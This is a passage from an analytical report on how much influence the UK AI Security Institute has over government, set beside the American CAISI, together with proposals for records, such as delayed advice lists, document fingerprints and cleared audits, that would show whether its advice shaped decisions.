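The same links make it hard to tell whose influence it was. Leung had led a governance team at OpenAI before she joined the institute in 2023, so she brought opinions of her own. As the prime minister's adviser she also worked on an AI agreement with Ukraine and on AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. The institute's tests had little bearing on either. The Cabinet Office credited Leung herself when it wrote that she had "helped shape the government's approach to advanced AI", and she could have given the same advice if the institute had never tested a model. Government can also influence the institute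 through these links. A GCHQ director who sits on the advisory board learns about the institute's work but can also steer it towards GCHQ's concerns.

In the press release for the Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government introduced her as both the prime minister's adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. She called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the pace of AI. She helped to run the organisation that wrote the report, so her praise shouldn't count as an independent account, even though she also advised the prime minister.

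Her departure is a rough test of whether the institute's access depended on her. If it did, that access should have weakened after September. Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser on 22 October, according to a Guardian report relayed in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). Five weeks later he was quoting the directors' letter to MPs. So the institute kept its access after losing its most direct link, though it still had other links in de Zoete, a former prime minister's adviser, and Leung, who still advises the Taskforce.

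### Does UK AISI have more influence than CAISI?

Transformer judged in July 2026 that UK AISI "appears to have more influence across government" than the American institute. Some of the evidence it cites doesn't show influence on government. UK AISI's larger budget and staff give it the means to influence decisions, and the vulnerabilities it found in American models show its value to companies. The article's more relevant evidence is that UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, contributes to regulation and has staff with close links to government.

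The article gives no example of a regulation, but Ofcom's letter to essential services, which cited the institute's test of Mythos, fits the description. The National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed the partnership. The point about staff was accurate in July but is now partly out of date.

| Kind of access | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Its directors write to the prime minister, who has cited them | In October 2026 officials reportedly planned to move three of its leaders to the White House |
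| Security agencies | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Chairs TRAINS, whose members include the National Security Agency |
| Other public bodies | Ofcom has cited its findings | Has an agreement with GSA on evaluating AI |
| Unreleased models | Voluntary, with recent refusals | Voluntary, with agreements covering at least five developers |
| Publishing | Publishes many of its tests | Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop, though reports on Chinese models continued |

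Transformer's judgement holds up for influence that outsiders can see. Several British decisions have drawn on UK AISI's findings, and no American decision has clearly done the same with CAISI's. But part of that difference may come from what each government makes public. British ministers like to mention their institute, while the White House has restricted what CAISI publishes. CAISI could have considerable influence through TRAINS without outsiders knowing. The American decisions were also larger, so a small influence on them might matter more than a large influence on a letter recommending basic cyber security.

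Transformer also disclosed that a managing director at its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had inspired one source's view of how political change happens. This connection is no reason to dismiss Transformer's evidence, most of which other sources support.

UK AISI's access to ministers hasn't protected its access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that neither company would let the institute test its new models, Anthropic for the second time in a month. Asked in Parliament about the first refusal, Burnham spoke in general terms about AI's risks and benefits. He also said giving AI minister Kanishka Narayan a seat in Cabinet had "lifted the level of the conversation" within government (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Narayan's promotion is another possible reason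 ministers now pay more attention to AI. CAISI has the opposite problem. The leading developers are American and within its government's reach, but senior officials seem to consult it less.

### What indirect evidence is worth

Without the unpublished papers, we have to judge an institute's influence by how governments treat it. A bigger budget is the weakest sign. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It didn't say how much of this was for the UK institute, and the year's security incidents could explain the increase. An increase in a year with few incidents, while similar research bodies were losing money, would be better evidence that ministers valued the institute's advice.

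Requests for more work are usually better evidence of influence, especially if they are specific and come from someone who has already received advice. An official who found the first briefing useless has little reason to ask for another. The strongest evidence would be repeated questions from a department outside the institute's chain of command about a decision it has to make. Broad new assignments are weaker evidence, because a government can also commission work to look busy or delay a decision.

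Memoirs can show what a minister thought at the time, but they come out late, and former British ministers have to submit theirs to the Cabinet Secretary before publication. Politicians also tend to remember good decisions as their own. A former minister who admitted that a briefing had changed their mind would therefore be a persuasive witness, more so than a former institute employee.

Evidence to a public inquiry is better still, because an inquiry set up by law can compel people to hand over documents written at the time. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry obtained the private notes Vallance kept as the government's chief scientific adviser, which recorded how ministers reacted to scientific advice. A similar inquiry into an AI disaster could settle many questions about UK AISI. But it would give a biased sample, because inquiries usually follow failures and so find more warnings that ministers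 ignored than warnings that worked. Without an inquiry, the public will normally have to wait about 20 years for the files to reach the National Archives.

### Records the institutes could publish

The institutes could provide much better evidence without revealing secrets. Each option has a cost.

| Record | What it would show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly count of exercises and briefings, by civilian department | That the work took place and who received it | Little staff time, but it rewards quantity |
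| Summary of each exercise's lessons | What officials learned | Some lessons reveal weaknesses |
| List of decisions advised on, published after two or three years | How often decisions followed the advice | Embarrassment, and a temptation to give advice by phone |
| Digital fingerprint of each private note, published at once | That the advice came before the decision | Almost no money, but no use until the note is released |
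| Record of officials' views before and after a briefing | Whether the advice changed their minds | Officials' time and some loss of candour |
| Review of a sample of files by auditors with security clearance | Whether officials relied on the advice | Salaries, clearances and a public summary that readers must take on trust |

The British government has precedent for this kind of openness. In October 2023 it published a paper on AI risks that drew on intelligence assessments (UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*). Ministers could also include a yearly count in their updates to Parliament. As technology secretary, Peter Kyle promised to "continue to update both Houses" on the institute's work (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*).

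A delayed list would be useful only if it included advice that ministers rejected. Otherwise it would become another list of achievements. Ministers would dislike publishing their refusals. They would agree more readily if the list came out after the next election, but it would then be less useful to voters. Officials could leave out individual decisions on security grounds, as long as they published how many they left out.

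The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word would change the code, so if the institute published the code in March and the document three years later, anyone could confirm that the text had not changed since March. This would settle the timing, which has been the hardest question to answer for the Mythos letter and the June export controls. But outsiders would also learn how many notes the institute was writing and when, which could be sensitive during a crisis.

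Auditors with security clearance could check whether anyone relied on the advice. They should choose the files themselves, since an institute would naturally offer those that show its successes. The National Audit Office already has a legal right to see departments' documents, but it examines how well the government spends money and is not allowed to question policy aims. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office could do similar work for Congress. Finding technical reviewers would be harder. Wallich told GovInsider that slow, restrictive clearance rules keep some experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions.

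Recording views before and after a briefing is the only option in the table designed to show that advice changed a decision. Exercises would be an easy place to start. Organisers could ask participants at the beginning and end which of several options they would choose, then publish the totals without naming anyone or describing the scenario. The results would be useful to the institute even if most officials gave the same answer both times.
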